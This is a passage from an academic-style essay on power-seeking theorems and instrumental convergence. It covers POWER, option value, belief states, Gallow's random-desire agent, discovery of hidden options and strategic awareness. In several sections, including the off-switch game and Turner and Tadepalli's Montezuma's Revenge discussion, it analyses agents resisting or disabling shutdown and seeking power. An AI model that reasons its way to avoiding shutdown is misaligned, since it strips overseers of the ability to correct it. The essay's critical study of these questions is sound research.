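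A harder case is one where the state includes an unread log of every action the agent has ever taken. No two histories then lead to the same state, so the map becomes a tree that branches equally everywhere, and every state has the same POWER if rewards are independent and identically distributed. If the robot has two buttons and the log keeps recording its choices even after it has switched itself off, there are 1,024 possible logs after ten steps, and 512 of them begin with each button, so neither button has an advantage. The critic who proposed this example found it absurd that adding an unread log could make instrumental convergence disappear.

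Turner accepted the calculation but didn't find the result absurd. Reward functions that ignore the log still favour the same actions. The tendency disappears only if every combination of world and log gets a separate reward, because most reward functions then depend on the agent's exact history, and any sequence of actions is easy to reward. He also objected that the log in the example keeps recording the agent's choices after they can no longer affect anything else, which an ordinary security camera wouldn't do. If the log stops at shutdown, switching off immediately leads to a single log that never changes, and the usual asymmetry returns.

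The critic wanted to weight reward functions by how likely we are to meet an AI system that pursues them, with simpler ones counting for more. Turner agreed that the goals people give to agents have a lot of structure, but he didn't think it was obvious that favouring simplicity would bring the tendency back. His reply about encodings shows that the count has a definite answer for a given agent. But the finer the description, the more of the counted permutations reward details that no designer would care about.

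If an agent plans in its own model, the relevant description of the world is the one in that model, which may distinguish fewer states than the agent's inputs allow. If the robot's model merges the Kitchen and the Workshop into a single state called "indoors", leaving looks best for only half of reward functions, as it did when the robot believed the Workshop door was locked.

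## Uncertainty the agent takes into account

The robot with an imaginary Garage on its map drives at the wall because it doesn't doubt the map. If it knew the map might be wrong, it could find out more before committing. Finding out more is useful only while more than one choice is still open, so an agent that knows it is uncertain can have a reason to keep its options open that a fully informed agent lacks.

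### When waiting is worth its cost

Suppose an agent must make one of two irreversible choices. One is worth 1 and the other 0, and the agent thinks each is equally likely to be the good one. Committing now yields 0.5 on average. Waiting lowers the reward by 0.1 but reveals which choice is good, so it yields 0.9, and the agent should wait. An agent that is already 95 per cent sure gets 0.95 on average by committing and 0.9 by waiting, so it should commit. If waiting reveals nothing, it only lowers the average reward, which at even odds falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

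Most real signals are informative but imperfect. Let p be the agent's confidence in the choice it currently favours, and suppose that waiting brings a signal that points to the good choice with probability q. If q is below p, even a contrary signal wouldn't change the agent's mind, so the signal doesn't help. If q is above p, the agent should follow the signal and will choose correctly with probability q. Waiting therefore yields max(p, q) − 0.1, so the agent should wait only if q is greater than p + 0.1.

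| Confidence now (p) | Gain from waiting, useless signal (q = 0.5) | Gain from waiting, q = 0.75 | Gain from waiting, perfect signal (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.10 | +0.15 | +0.40 |
| 0.7 | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.20 |
| 0.95 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.05 |

The agent gains most by waiting when it knows little and expects to learn a lot. An agent that improves over time could therefore commit blindly at first because it cannot learn, start to wait once it can, and finally commit at once because it already knows enough.

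Whether the agent waits depends on its own confidence, justified or not, so an error it doesn't notice gives it no reason to wait. If the agent is 95 per cent sure but right only 60 per cent of the time, it will commit and get 0.6 on average, when waiting would have brought 0.9.

### Option value in economics

Economists developed this reasoning for environmental decisions. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how uncertainty about a project's environmental costs should affect whether to go ahead. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model in its simplest form. A planner decides now whether to develop a tract of land or preserve it. Development is permanent, but preserved land can still be developed later. Before that second decision, the planner learns the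 later benefits of both uses.

Let B₀ be the later benefit of preserving the land and B₁ the later benefit of having developed it. A planner who leaves the land alone at first and then learns both numbers can expect E[max(B₀, B₁)]. A planner who replaces the unknown numbers with their averages expects only max(E[B₀], E[B₁]). The difference is the option value:

option value = E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁]).

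It is never negative, because someone who learns more can always ignore it and choose as before. In the waiting example with a perfect signal, the option value is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 at even odds and 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 at 95 per cent confidence, so it exceeds the cost of 0.1 only at even odds. The formula doesn't require the planner to dislike risk. It does require learning, and Fisher points out that without it a planner would gain nothing by postponing the decision. (He also admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have simply used the averages.)

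Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, calls the resulting preference for flexible decisions the "irreversibility effect". Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the rule that investors should commit to a project only when deferring it costs more than the expected value of the information they would gain by waiting.

I. J. Good had already proved a more general result in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). An agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses, and it expects to do strictly better if some possible observation would change its choice. The proof uses the same inequality, that the average of the maxima is at least the maximum of the averages.

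Good's result assumes that looking changes only what the agent knows. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes a case where it changes more. An agent will soon decide whether to hand over one paperclip. An infallible predictor has already given it 100 paperclips if the prediction was that it would hand one over, and nothing otherwise. The agent can either hear the prediction at no charge or give up 90 paperclips to stay ignorant. Suppose it judges each act by what the act would indicate about the prediction. It foresees that once it knows the prediction it will refuse to hand over the paperclip, so it expects to end up with nothing. If it stays ignorant, it will hand over the paperclip and expects to keep 100 − 90 − 1 = 9, so it chooses to stay ignorant.

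An agent may also value flexibility without having any particular signal in mind. The economist David Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices between menus, which are sets of options that an agent will choose from later. He assumed that a larger menu is never worse than a smaller one it contains. He also assumed that if adding some options to a menu brings no benefit, adding them to a larger menu brings none either. An agent that ranks menus in this way acts as if it will discover its utility function before it has to choose, and as if the value of a menu M were

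V(M) = Σₛ max over b in M of uₛ(b),

where each uₛ is a utility function it might turn out to have, scaled by how much that possibility counts. A robot that is sure of its tastes values access to both the Kitchen and the Workshop exactly as much as access to the better room alone. If it would pay extra to have both, it is acting as if it might change its mind.

The irreversibility effect is less general than Good's result. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the conclusions need changing when a planner can develop any share of the land rather than all or none. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* adds that the effect fails for decision makers who strongly dislike uneven benefits over time. More information is still worth having in such cases, but expecting it no longer guarantees that the more flexible first step is best.

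### Which action keeps options open

Option value favours actions the agent can undo, which are often the ones that avoid shutdown. Suppose the household robot knows that Off is worth 0.7 per step in the long run, and thinks the Workshop is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0. It can go and look, which reduces its reward by the equivalent of 0.1 per step, and come back to switch itself off if the Workshop is worthless. Looking first yields an expected 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.75, more than the 0.7 from switching off at once. So the robot goes to look, even though the Workshop's average value of 0.5 is below that of Off. If it already knew that the Workshop was worthless, it would shut down immediately.

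The opposite holds if shutdown is the reversible choice. If someone will restart the robot when more is known, and the robot could not return after leaving, option value favours switching off.

A similar reversal can occur when the information comes from a person who can switch the agent off. In that case, greater certainty can lead the agent to resist shutdown. Suppose that carrying on is worth either 1 or −1, with equal probability, and shutdown is worth 0. The person knows which it is and will switch the agent off only if it is −1. Disabling the switch and carrying on is worth 0 on average, and so is shutting down at once, but leaving the switch alone is worth 0.5. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) analyses this kind of situation. An agent that is certain that carrying on is worth 1 gains nothing from the switch, and if the person sometimes presses it by mistake, the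 agent does better to disable it.

Keeping options open can also mean not acquiring resources. In Arrow and Fisher's setting, developing the land is the irreversible step, so uncertainty is a reason to restrict development. Fisher shows that the same formula applies to a firm deciding whether to build a factory. Suppose the factory costs 10 and produces one item per period forever, the interest rate is 10 per cent, and the price of the item is 1 now but is equally likely to be 1.5 or 0.5 from next period on. Building now brings in 1 plus an expected 10, for an expected profit of 1. If the firm waits, it will build only if the price rises, for a profit of 16.5 − 10 = 6.5. The expected profit from waiting is half of that, or 2.95 after discounting by one period, so the firm should wait. If it knew that the price would stay at 1, waiting would bring a profit of only 0.91, so it should build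 now. Better knowledge can therefore remove the reason to keep options open and make an agent acquire a productive resource sooner.

### The agent's uncertainty and the observer's

Kreps's formula looks much like POWER, but its sum is part of the agent's own evaluation, whereas the average in POWER reflects an observer's uncertainty.

In the waiting example, the two possibilities can be treated as two reward functions, each of which gives 1 to a different choice. An agent that knows its reward function gets 1 by committing and 0.9 by waiting, so waiting is optimal for neither reward function. An observer who can't tell which reward function the agent has will assign a probability of one half to each choice and zero to waiting. But if the agent is as uncertain as the observer and expects to find out which one it has, it will always wait.

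The power theorems hold even for agents with nothing left to learn, so they don't depend on option value. Option value is an additional incentive that depends on what the agent expects to learn. Accounting for both incentives requires a model in which the agent itself is uncertain.

### Partial observability and belief states

The usual model for an agent that can't see its whole situation is the partially observable Markov decision process. At each step the agent gets an observation that depends on the state but may not identify it. A belief state is the agent's list of probabilities for the possible states, given everything it has done and observed. After action a and observation o, the agent updates its belief b by Bayes' rule:

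b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s).

The sum gives the chance of reaching s′ according to the old belief, and O is the chance of the observation if the agent is in s′. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to being in the Kitchen or the Workshop, and its sensor identifies the right room 75 per cent of the time. One reading of "Kitchen" raises its belief in the Kitchen to 75 per cent, and a second independent one raises it to 90 per cent. The memoryless robot discussed earlier, which confused these two rooms, had no belief state, but it would have known where it was if it had kept track of its moves.

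By a standard result, the agent's belief contains everything from the past that matters for its choice. Beliefs can therefore serve as the states of a new, fully observable decision problem, and an optimal policy for that problem is also optimal for the original one. In the new problem, looking around is an ordinary action whose value includes any option value.

The power theorems don't automatically extend to environments whose states are the agent's beliefs. Turner and colleagues define their environments as finite, but even two underlying states allow infinitely many beliefs. The rewards of beliefs also aren't independent, because a belief's expected reward is an average of the underlying states' rewards. Swapping the rewards of two beliefs without changing any others is therefore usually impossible.

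Continuing to attach rewards to the underlying states avoids this problem. For a fixed starting belief, every policy produces a list of expected visits to those states, so the four-step counting proof could still apply. But the proof relies on copies, which uncertainty tends to eliminate.

Suppose two identical doors lead from the Dock to the Kitchen and the Workshop. The robot doesn't know which is which, and it has to stay in the room it enters. It knows its reward for each room, and a sensor at the doors identifies the rooms correctly with probability q. With uniform rewards and γ close to 1, the robot ends up in the better room with probability q, so leaving is worth q · 2/3 + (1 − q) · 1/3 on average. Since the reward in Off is uniform too, this is also the share of reward functions for which leaving is better:

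share = 1/3 + q/3.

The share in favour of leaving is one half with a useless sensor, 58 per cent at q = 0.75, and two thirds with a perfect sensor. When q is below 1, every way of leaving is a gamble between rooms, so the usual theorem doesn't apply, as in the earlier example with two gambles. Here, though, the majority still favours leaving. If we extend the definition of POWER to beliefs, the sensor also raises the POWER the robot has before it picks a door, from 1/2 to as much as 2/3, without adding any doors, so information can be a form of power. But these are calculations for one small map, and a general theorem would need conditions on what the agent can observe as well as on where it can go.

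### Random desires and uncertain consequences

Sometimes an agent can't find out what an action will do before it has to act. Gallow's main results describe how this uncertainty affects Sia, an agent whose desires are unknown. He represents Sia's desires by assigning a number to every complete way the world might turn out, and he samples these numbers randomly and independently. Every possible world has the same average value, and a value is as likely to lie a given distance above that average as below it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) similarly uses a "random agent" with a randomly generated utility function.

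In what Gallow calls a "grand world" decision, Sia can care about how an outcome comes about, so each action leads to its own set of possible worlds. For instance, if Sia wants to calculate digits of π, it may count the time needed to seize resources as a drawback.

For a single decision with no later choices, Gallow proves that Sia is exactly as likely to prefer action A to action B as the reverse. No action in such a decision can therefore have more than a 50 per cent chance of being the best, because it would have to beat every other action, and it has only a 50 per cent chance of beating any one of them. Gallow also proves that with n actions, each has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen, which is a minimum of 25 per cent for three actions and 12.5 per cent for four.

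Within these limits, he finds a bias towards actions that leave less to chance. If the values of worlds follow a normal distribution, the typical spread of an action's expected utility is proportional to

√(Σ P(w)²),

where P(w) is the probability that the action leads to world w. This is 1 for an action with a certain result, 0.71 for a coin toss between two worlds and 0.1 for an even spread over a hundred. An action with many possible results averages over many unrelated values, so it is seldom very good or very bad, and the best of several actions is usually one with an extreme value. The effect is modest. If Sia has one certain action and two coin tosses, it picks the certain one about 37 per cent of the time and each coin toss about 32 per cent of the time.

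Sia's second bias is towards keeping its present desires. Suppose that Sia can either choose between prizes a and b with its current desires or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. It then compares the better of the two worlds where it keeps its desires with the one world where it changes them. If the values of these three worlds are drawn independently from the same distribution, Sia keeps its desires two thirds of the time. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, however, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

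The third bias favours actions that allow more choices later, and it can be very strong. In Gallow's "Take or Wait?" example, a different prize is on offer each day, and the game ends when Sia takes one. With five equally promising prizes, Sia waits on the first day 80 per cent of the time, just as the car on the one-way street usually drove on from the first of its five places. This is consistent with the result about even odds, because any two complete plans are equally likely to be the better one, but four of the five plans begin by waiting.

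The option that leaves an agent more choices isn't always the safer one. Gallow imagines a game in which Sia can either stop, and certainly live, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Most plans begin by playing, so he concludes that Sia will probably play. However, these plans also leave more to chance, which counts against them. When a commenter raised a similar conflict between the bias towards more later choices and the bias against leaving things to chance, Gallow replied that he had no idea which would be stronger. We can calculate the result for a version with at most two rounds. If Sia gives each of the five possible endings an independent, normally distributed value, it plays the first round about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent if the gun is empty. In this version, the number of later choices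 therefore matters far more than the uncertainty.

Gallow doubts that any of these biases favours disempowering people. A world without humans might be more predictable, but the outcome of trying to get rid of them would depend on how they responded, so trying could leave more to chance than the alternatives. People might restrict Sia's later choices, but they also give it choices to make, and a future without them might contain fewer. Sia might resist being switched off or altered to preserve its desires, but people might help it satisfy those desires as well as threaten them. Gallow adds that a bias can make an action more likely and still leave it unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but unlikely to say either.

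Gallow also separates two claims that Bostrom's thesis joins: that something would help an agent achieve its goals, and that the agent will pursue it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* takes up this distinction. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his aims, but he doesn't try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. Some people reply that a superintelligence would face only small drawbacks in pursuing such things. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about the superintelligence's desires.

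Gallow's results depend heavily on treating the values of different worlds as unrelated. An agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will probably also like one with a million and one, however it got them. If Sia cared only about the number of paperclips, thousands of different plans would share the same aim, and those that began by securing a supply of metal might do better almost every time. Gallow's way of sampling desires makes that pattern rare by construction. His objection to a general prediction of disaster is still strong, because the third bias supports disempowerment only if attacking people resembles waiting for more prizes rather than taking the first. Random desires alone can't settle which it resembles, and Gallow assigns no probabilities to the decisions Sia might face because he knows of no natural way to do so.

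## Options the agent has not discovered

Gallow's Sia may be unsure what an action will lead to, but it considers every action available to it. Real agents consider far fewer of the actions available to them, and they won't take one they haven't considered, however well it would serve their goals. An agent can also discover new options, so it may start or stop seeking power without any change in what it wants.

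### POWER for an agent with limited knowledge

POWER assumes optimal choice, so it can credit an agent with opportunities it has no way of finding, like the twitches that might save someone facing a dozen soldiers. Turner's remedy in that talk was to count only the opportunities an agent can easily exploit. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues make this idea exact with a function called pol. Given a reward function and a discount rate, pol returns a policy, which they describe informally as the best one the agent knows about. POWER relative to pol is

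POWER_pol(s, γ) = E[(1 − γ) · V_pol(s′, γ)]

Here s′ is the next state after s when the agent follows the policy that pol returns, and V_pol is the discounted total reward that this policy then earns in the true environment. The average runs over reward functions, as before, and over chance events. At γ = 1, the definition uses a limit, which is the agent's long-run average reward per step. If pol always returns an optimal policy, the result is ordinary POWER. The formula takes pol as given, so using it requires working out separately which plans a particular agent can find.

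The appendix illustrates the definition with a small map. From the start, half of the agent's actions lead to a left-hand state and half to a right-hand state. On the left, half of the actions lead to outcome 1 and half to outcome 2. On the right, one action leads to outcome 3, another leads to outcome 4, and all the others lead to outcome 5. The agent stays forever in whichever outcome it reaches. The example works because there are 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ actions, a number with about ten billion digits.

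The agent learns by trying actions at random in a simulator. It soon learns how to reach outcomes 1, 2 and 5, but it will almost certainly never find the two special actions on the right. Turner and colleagues compare three stages of the agent's knowledge, for any distribution that draws the outcomes' rewards independently. The table gives the values for uniform rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 1. The third row and the last column are additions to their example.

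| Outcomes the agent knows how to reach | POWER at the start | POWER on the left | POWER on the right | Share of reward functions for which it goes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (acts at random) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Rewards make no difference |
| 1, 2 and 5 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1, 2, 5 and one hidden outcome | 4/5 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| All five | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 2/5 |

Every fraction for an informed agent comes from the earlier rule that the largest of n uniform numbers averages n/(n + 1). In the second row, the agent knows two outcomes on the left and one on the right, so going left counts as seeking power relative to what it knows. By the ordinary definition, going left gives up power, because an optimal policy can reach three outcomes from the right.

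The agent can gain power by moving to a state where its present knowledge is more useful, or by learning. Learning the two special actions raises its POWER on the right from 1/2 to 3/4, even though the map stays the same.

The same measure applies to the robots with wrong maps, whose average rewards at the Dock are values of POWER relative to pol. The formula uses the reward the agent actually receives, so options the agent only imagines do not add to its power.

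An agent that knows all five outcomes and always picks the worst has a POWER of 1/6, less than an agent that acts at random, even though it fully controls the result. POWER relative to pol measures how well the agent's behaviour serves its reward function, so it is a poor guide to how much an agent that chooses badly can affect other people.

### New behaviour from an unchanged goal

Suppose the number of outcomes the agent knows about grows from three to five while its reward function stays fixed. Turner and colleagues don't work out this case, so these numbers illustrate the idea only for their map.

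With three known outcomes, the agent goes left if outcome 1 or 2 is the best of the three, which holds for 2/3 of reward functions. With five, it goes left for only 2/5. To find how many reward functions change the agent's direction, note that a hidden outcome is the best of all five for 2/5 of them. Knowing that a hidden outcome is best tells us nothing about the order of the other three, so in 2/3 of these cases the agent would have gone left before the discovery. The share that changes direction is

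2/5 × 2/3 = 4/15,

or about 27 per cent. None changes from right to left, because both new outcomes are on the right. As a check, 2/3 − 4/15 = 2/5.

Among agents that go left at first, two in five would go right after learning about the hidden outcomes. Tests beforehand would not distinguish these agents from the rest. Each agent would also rank outcomes 1, 2 and 5 the same way before and after the discovery. A sudden change in behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an agent's goal has changed. A better test would be to block the new option and see whether the old behaviour returns.

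More generally, suppose the agent knows a outcomes on the left and b on the right, and then discovers h more on the right. The share of reward functions that change its direction is

a/(a + b) × h/(a + b + h).

If going left leads only to a single shutdown outcome and the agent knows one alternative, it shuts down for half of all reward functions. If it discovers eight more alternatives, it shuts down for only a tenth, so 40 per cent of all reward functions switch from making it shut down to making it avoid shutdown. If it instead discovers eight kinds of standby that it can enter only by switching off, it stays on for only a tenth.

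Whether learning makes an agent seek power depends on which options it has yet to discover. Shutdown is usually simple and easier to find than plans that need many steps and a running agent, so most of what a capable agent has yet to discover plausibly requires staying on. But a discovery can also remove a reason to seek power. For example, an agent that wants more computers to solve a hard problem may find an efficient method that runs on the computer it already has. The counting argument covers neither tendency because it takes the full list of options as given.

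Even when a discovery changes the agent's choice, the benefit may be small. On the five-outcome map, the discovery raises the average reward by 5/6 − 3/4 = 1/12. The agent gains under only 2/5 of reward functions, so the average gain among those is 5/24, or about 0.21. If the newly found route carried a penalty or a risk, some agents with these reward functions would keep their old choice.

### Preferences about things nobody has thought of

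The calculation assumes that the reward function already assigns a value to outcomes the agent has never encountered. This assumption is natural for a reward function written into a program, but less natural for a person who has just heard of an entirely new kind of job. Economists who study growing awareness have had to specify what stays the same when a person learns of a new option.

Karni and Vierø's *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013) describes a decision maker whose set of available acts expands. It assumes that the decision maker's ranking of lotteries doesn't depend on which acts are under consideration. Like the fixed reward function on the five-outcome map, this assumption lets new options change what the agent does but not reverse its ranking of the old ones. A 2012 version of the paper motivates a related assumption with the idea that people's preferences about satisfying basic needs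 don't change. An agent that values outcomes by how far they meet such needs can apply its old standards to something it has just discovered.

Karni and Vierø distinguish between an agent's discovery of new consequences, new acts, and new links between acts and consequences. When the agent discovers a new link, it starts to treat as possible an event that it had regarded as impossible. The household robot, for example, may never have thought of the Workshop, or it may know that the Workshop exists but not that the Kitchen leads there. It can't plan to go there in either case, but it can want to go there only if it knows the Workshop exists.

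An agent that discovers a new possibility also has to change its beliefs. Ordinary Bayesian updating rules out possibilities and shares their probability among those that remain, but here the agent has to assign probability to a new one. In Karni and Vierø's account, the events it already knew about keep their relative likelihoods. Suppose the robot thinks a closed door is twice as likely to lead to a bedroom as to a bathroom, with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. It then learns that houses can have cellars and gives the cellar a probability of 1/4. The probabilities of the bedroom and bathroom fall to 1/2 and 1/4, which keeps their ratio at two to one. The rule doesn't determine the cellar's probability, and philosophers disagree about whether the old ratios should always stay the same.

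An agent may also expect to discover something it can't yet describe. Karni and Vierø (2016), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, give such an agent beliefs about the chance of discovering unknown consequences, and a utility for consequences that it can't imagine and that may not exist. Suppose the best known outcome on the left is worth 0.6 to an agent and the only known outcome on the right is worth 0.5. If it values the unknown at 0.9, it will go right when it thinks the chance of finding something new there is above 25 per cent. If it values the unknown at 0.2, it will go left whatever the chance. The agent's choice can therefore depend on its attitude to the unknown, which can't be inferred from how it ranks known outcomes.

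### How hard an option is to find

In the five-outcome example, the agent can take any of its actions from the start but doesn't know which ones are special. In the model of Halpern and colleagues, the agent can't take a hidden action until its "explore" action has uncovered it. The key quantity is then the discovery probability D(j, t), the chance that the t-th attempt at exploring succeeds, given that all earlier attempts have failed and j actions remain hidden.

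How D changes with t depends on the search. Someone looking for the power button on a new phone becomes more likely to find it with each failure, because fewer places are left to look. In a search for a mathematical proof, each failure is a reason to be less hopeful, since there may be no proof. If the agent tests possibilities at random, D stays constant.

The chance that one hidden action is still hidden after t attempts is

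(1 − D(1, 1)) × (1 − D(1, 2)) × … × (1 − D(1, t)).

Halpern and colleagues work through the case D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)², where this product equals (t + 2)/(2(t + 1)). The product stays above one half, so the agent has less than an even chance of finding the action, however long it searches. This holds even if the agent knows that exactly one action is missing and exactly how much reward that action would bring, just as a mathematician can know the value of a proof without having it. The table compares this case with two others.

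| Chance of success on attempt t | Found within 10 attempts | Found within 100 attempts | Found within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(t + 1)² | 45% | 49.5% | Just under 50% |
| 1/(t + 1) | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1/100 every time | 10% | 63% | More than 99.9% |

The search with a constant 1 per cent chance does worst at first but best in the long run. Whether the agent can be almost sure of success depends on the sum of D(1, t) over all attempts. If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no learning algorithm can guarantee near-optimal behaviour. If the sum is infinite, an algorithm by Halpern and colleagues can, even without being given the number of states or actions.

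Even if the sum is infinite, the agent may need a very long time to succeed. If the sum grows like the logarithm of the number of attempts, as in the second row, reducing the chance of failure to 1 per cent takes about a hundred attempts. If it grows like the logarithm of the logarithm, reaching 1 per cent can take around e¹⁰⁰ attempts, or about 10⁴³. The agent on the five-outcome map has a constant chance of finding a hidden outcome on each attempt, so in principle it will eventually succeed, but the chance is too small for that guarantee to have any practical value.

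An agent that has searched for a long time without finding a new action may also learn little about how many remain hidden. The theorems assume that an action is easier to find when more are hidden, but Halpern and colleagues also examine a case where it is harder, with D(j, t) = 1/(t + j). If 9,000 actions are hidden, the agent has a 90 per cent chance of finding none of them in its first 1,000 attempts. An agent with an upper bound on the number of actions can work out when it has searched enough, but an agent without one may end up with a tiny fraction of the best possible reward. People who search a system's options for dangerous ones could face the same difficulty, since they can't conclude from a fruitless search that such options are rare unless they know something about how the options would turn up.

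If the agent finds both hidden outcomes with probability d and otherwise finds neither, then by the earlier count it goes left for an average of 2/3 − (4/15)d of reward functions. When d is 1/2, that share is 8/15, which is still a small majority.

An agent can learn about options from others instead of discovering them itself. Halpern and colleagues mention that video game players can often look up the available moves on a website, and that engineers may have to supply a robot's actions by hand if finding them would take too long. A single sentence describing an option can replace a search that would never have ended. What an agent could discover by trial and error is therefore a poor estimate of what it will know if it can read or was trained on what people have written.

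### Leaving the first room of Montezuma's Revenge

Whether an agent finds its options also affects whether changing its reward can redirect it. Turner and Tadepalli show this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player gets past deadly traps and collects items such as keys and swords. The game is hard for learning algorithms because it rarely gives rewards.

The argument begins with an ideal planner that receives a reward for the screen it sees after 1,000 steps. It knows how to reach every screen possible at that point and picks the one with the highest reward. Far more of these screens lie outside the first room than inside it, since leaving makes more rooms, point totals and collections of items possible. Let n be the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't, rounded down. In every orbit of reward functions, at least n times as many functions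 lead the planner to leave the room as lead it to stay.

A real learning algorithm has to find those rooms first. According to Turner and Tadepalli, the standard algorithm DQN explores too poorly to train an agent to leave the first room. The agent never receives the rewards in other rooms during training, so they can't affect what it learns. Making a distant sword worth ten times as much would not change its behaviour. Because no permutation of the rewards leads the agent out, the counting theorem doesn't apply.

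They next imagine an algorithm that can explore three more rooms, with rewards that depend on which items the player holds at the end. The first room contains a key and one of the others contains a sword. They argue that if the agent stays, the key must be worth more than the sword, and that swapping the two values would make it leave to get the sword. But their list of possible results also includes finishing with both items. When both have positive value, the pair is worth more than the key alone, so an agent that knows how to get both would leave whichever item was worth more. The swap matters only if something stops the agent from getting both. Their conclusion that this algorithm tends to leave holds either way.

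Go-Explore searches much more widely than DQN and remembers how to return to the places it has found. Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be more retargetable because it discovers more of the final results that a reward function could favour. From such comparisons they infer that better algorithms are generally better partly because people can direct them towards more kinds of outcome. The support for these claims varies widely.

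| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The ideal planner leaves the room for at least n times as many reward functions | Proof in an appendix, with an informal version in the main text |
| DQN can't be retargeted out of the first room | Follows from the definition, given that DQN never gets out |
| An algorithm that explores three more rooms can be retargeted | Semi-formal argument about an imagined algorithm |
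| Go-Explore is more retargetable than DQN | Judgement based on how well it explores |
| More impressive algorithms are generally more retargetable | Speculation, which the authors label as such |
| Advanced reinforcement learning will tend to train agents that seek power in the real world | Depends on the previous claim and on further speculation about what training produces |

Another of their examples shows why a safe result in testing can be misleading. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for being in the game's initial state and 0 elsewhere. Any reasonable algorithm will learn to stay put. If we move the reward to the final state, a weak algorithm still won't get there, but a strong one will learn to play through the whole level. Both algorithms look equally harmless under the first reward function, even though only the strong one can be redirected by changing the reward.

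Turner and Tadepalli applied the same reasoning to the agents of 2022. They wrote that training an agent to complete a task was not dangerous at the time, because the agent could not learn the complicated actions needed to stay on against its designers' wishes. On their account, optimal policies already tended to keep the agent on, and agents were safe only because they couldn't find those policies. If that is right, agents become less safe as they get better at exploring.

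Extending the argument from the game to the real world is harder to justify than extending it from DQN to Go-Explore. In Montezuma's Revenge, nearly everything a better explorer discovers lies outside the first room, and the reward depends on final results by construction. In an office or a laboratory, a better explorer would find many options that need no additional power, and designers could limit the rewards to those. The analysis supports the claim that exploration makes more outcomes available to the agent, but how many of those outcomes involve gaining power depends on the environment and the rewards people choose.

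### Strategic awareness

Many agents perform very well without knowing any options that involve power over people. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, treats knowledge of such options as a separate condition in his argument about AI risk. He says an agent that plans has "strategic awareness" if the models it plans with represent reasonably accurately what would follow from gaining and keeping power over humans and the real-world environment.

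As a rough test, he suggests asking what would happen if the agent had access to more computing power, and what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. A strategically aware agent could use its models to answer such questions about as well as humans can. It must also use these models when it makes plans. A language model that describes the benefits of avoiding shutdown in an essay doesn't meet the condition if that knowledge doesn't influence its own choices.

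AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, plans many moves ahead and chooses them very well, but its models cover only the board. Keeping its computer switched on would help it win, but it can't plan to do so because nothing in its models represents a computer. Carlsmith thinks the self-driving cars of the time also failed the test, since they combined a simple route map with short-term predictions about traffic, though he hadn't looked into them closely. These examples show that a system can be good at planning without having broad knowledge of the world. Making AlphaGo search deeper would improve its play without bringing it any closer to seeking power outside the game.

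In the terms of the power theorems, AlphaGo's only options are games of Go. The theorems may still describe its play, such as a preference for positions that leave it more good moves, but they can't predict that it will resist shutdown.

Whether future systems will have strategic awareness depends partly on economics. Carlsmith points out that tasks such as translating languages or classifying proteins didn't seem to need it, at least at 2021 levels of performance, and that specialised systems may need less of it. But he argues that many tasks people want to automate would benefit from it, and that building strategically aware planners may be the most efficient way to get other abilities. His definition allows for degrees of strategic awareness.

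Knowing that power would help is also different from knowing how to get it. An agent might correctly predict that more computing power would improve its results but have no idea how to obtain any. Its POWER relative to pol is then no higher than if it had never made the prediction. But it now has something specific to look for, unlike an agent that tests actions at random. In the model of Halpern and colleagues, a more directed search would mean a higher discovery probability, so strategic awareness could help an agent find routes to power sooner, even if it knows none at the start.

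## From what would help a goal to what a trained agent pursues

An agent may know that power would help it and how to get some, and still decide not to seek it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the case for AI catastrophe overlooks this possibility. Like Gallow, he separates two claims in Bostrom's thesis, which he calls Goal Realization (some means would help with a wide range of goals) and Goal Pursuit (a wide range of agents would probably pursue those means). The argument for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is that agents would probably pursue those means so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

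Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people who want money or influence don't want to rule the world.

Better planning and more knowledge close part of the gap between Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit, because capable agents more often see how power would help and find a way to get it. But competence makes agents follow their own goals more closely, whether or not those goals favor seeking power. Better planning would not lead Thorstad to rob the bank, or lead the household robot to keep itself running if its rewards make Off the best state.

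In Turner's model, the reward function covers everything the agent cares about, including its scruples. If the robot minds pushing past someone on its way to the Kitchen, the states in which it has done so have low rewards, and the optimal policy takes this into account. The bank example therefore does not affect the proofs, but it is another reason to doubt that every permutation should get equal weight.

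### Dreamland and the old lady

An earlier version of the paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), listed five challenges to the theorems. The later version develops three, called premise shifting, threat durability and motivational inertness.

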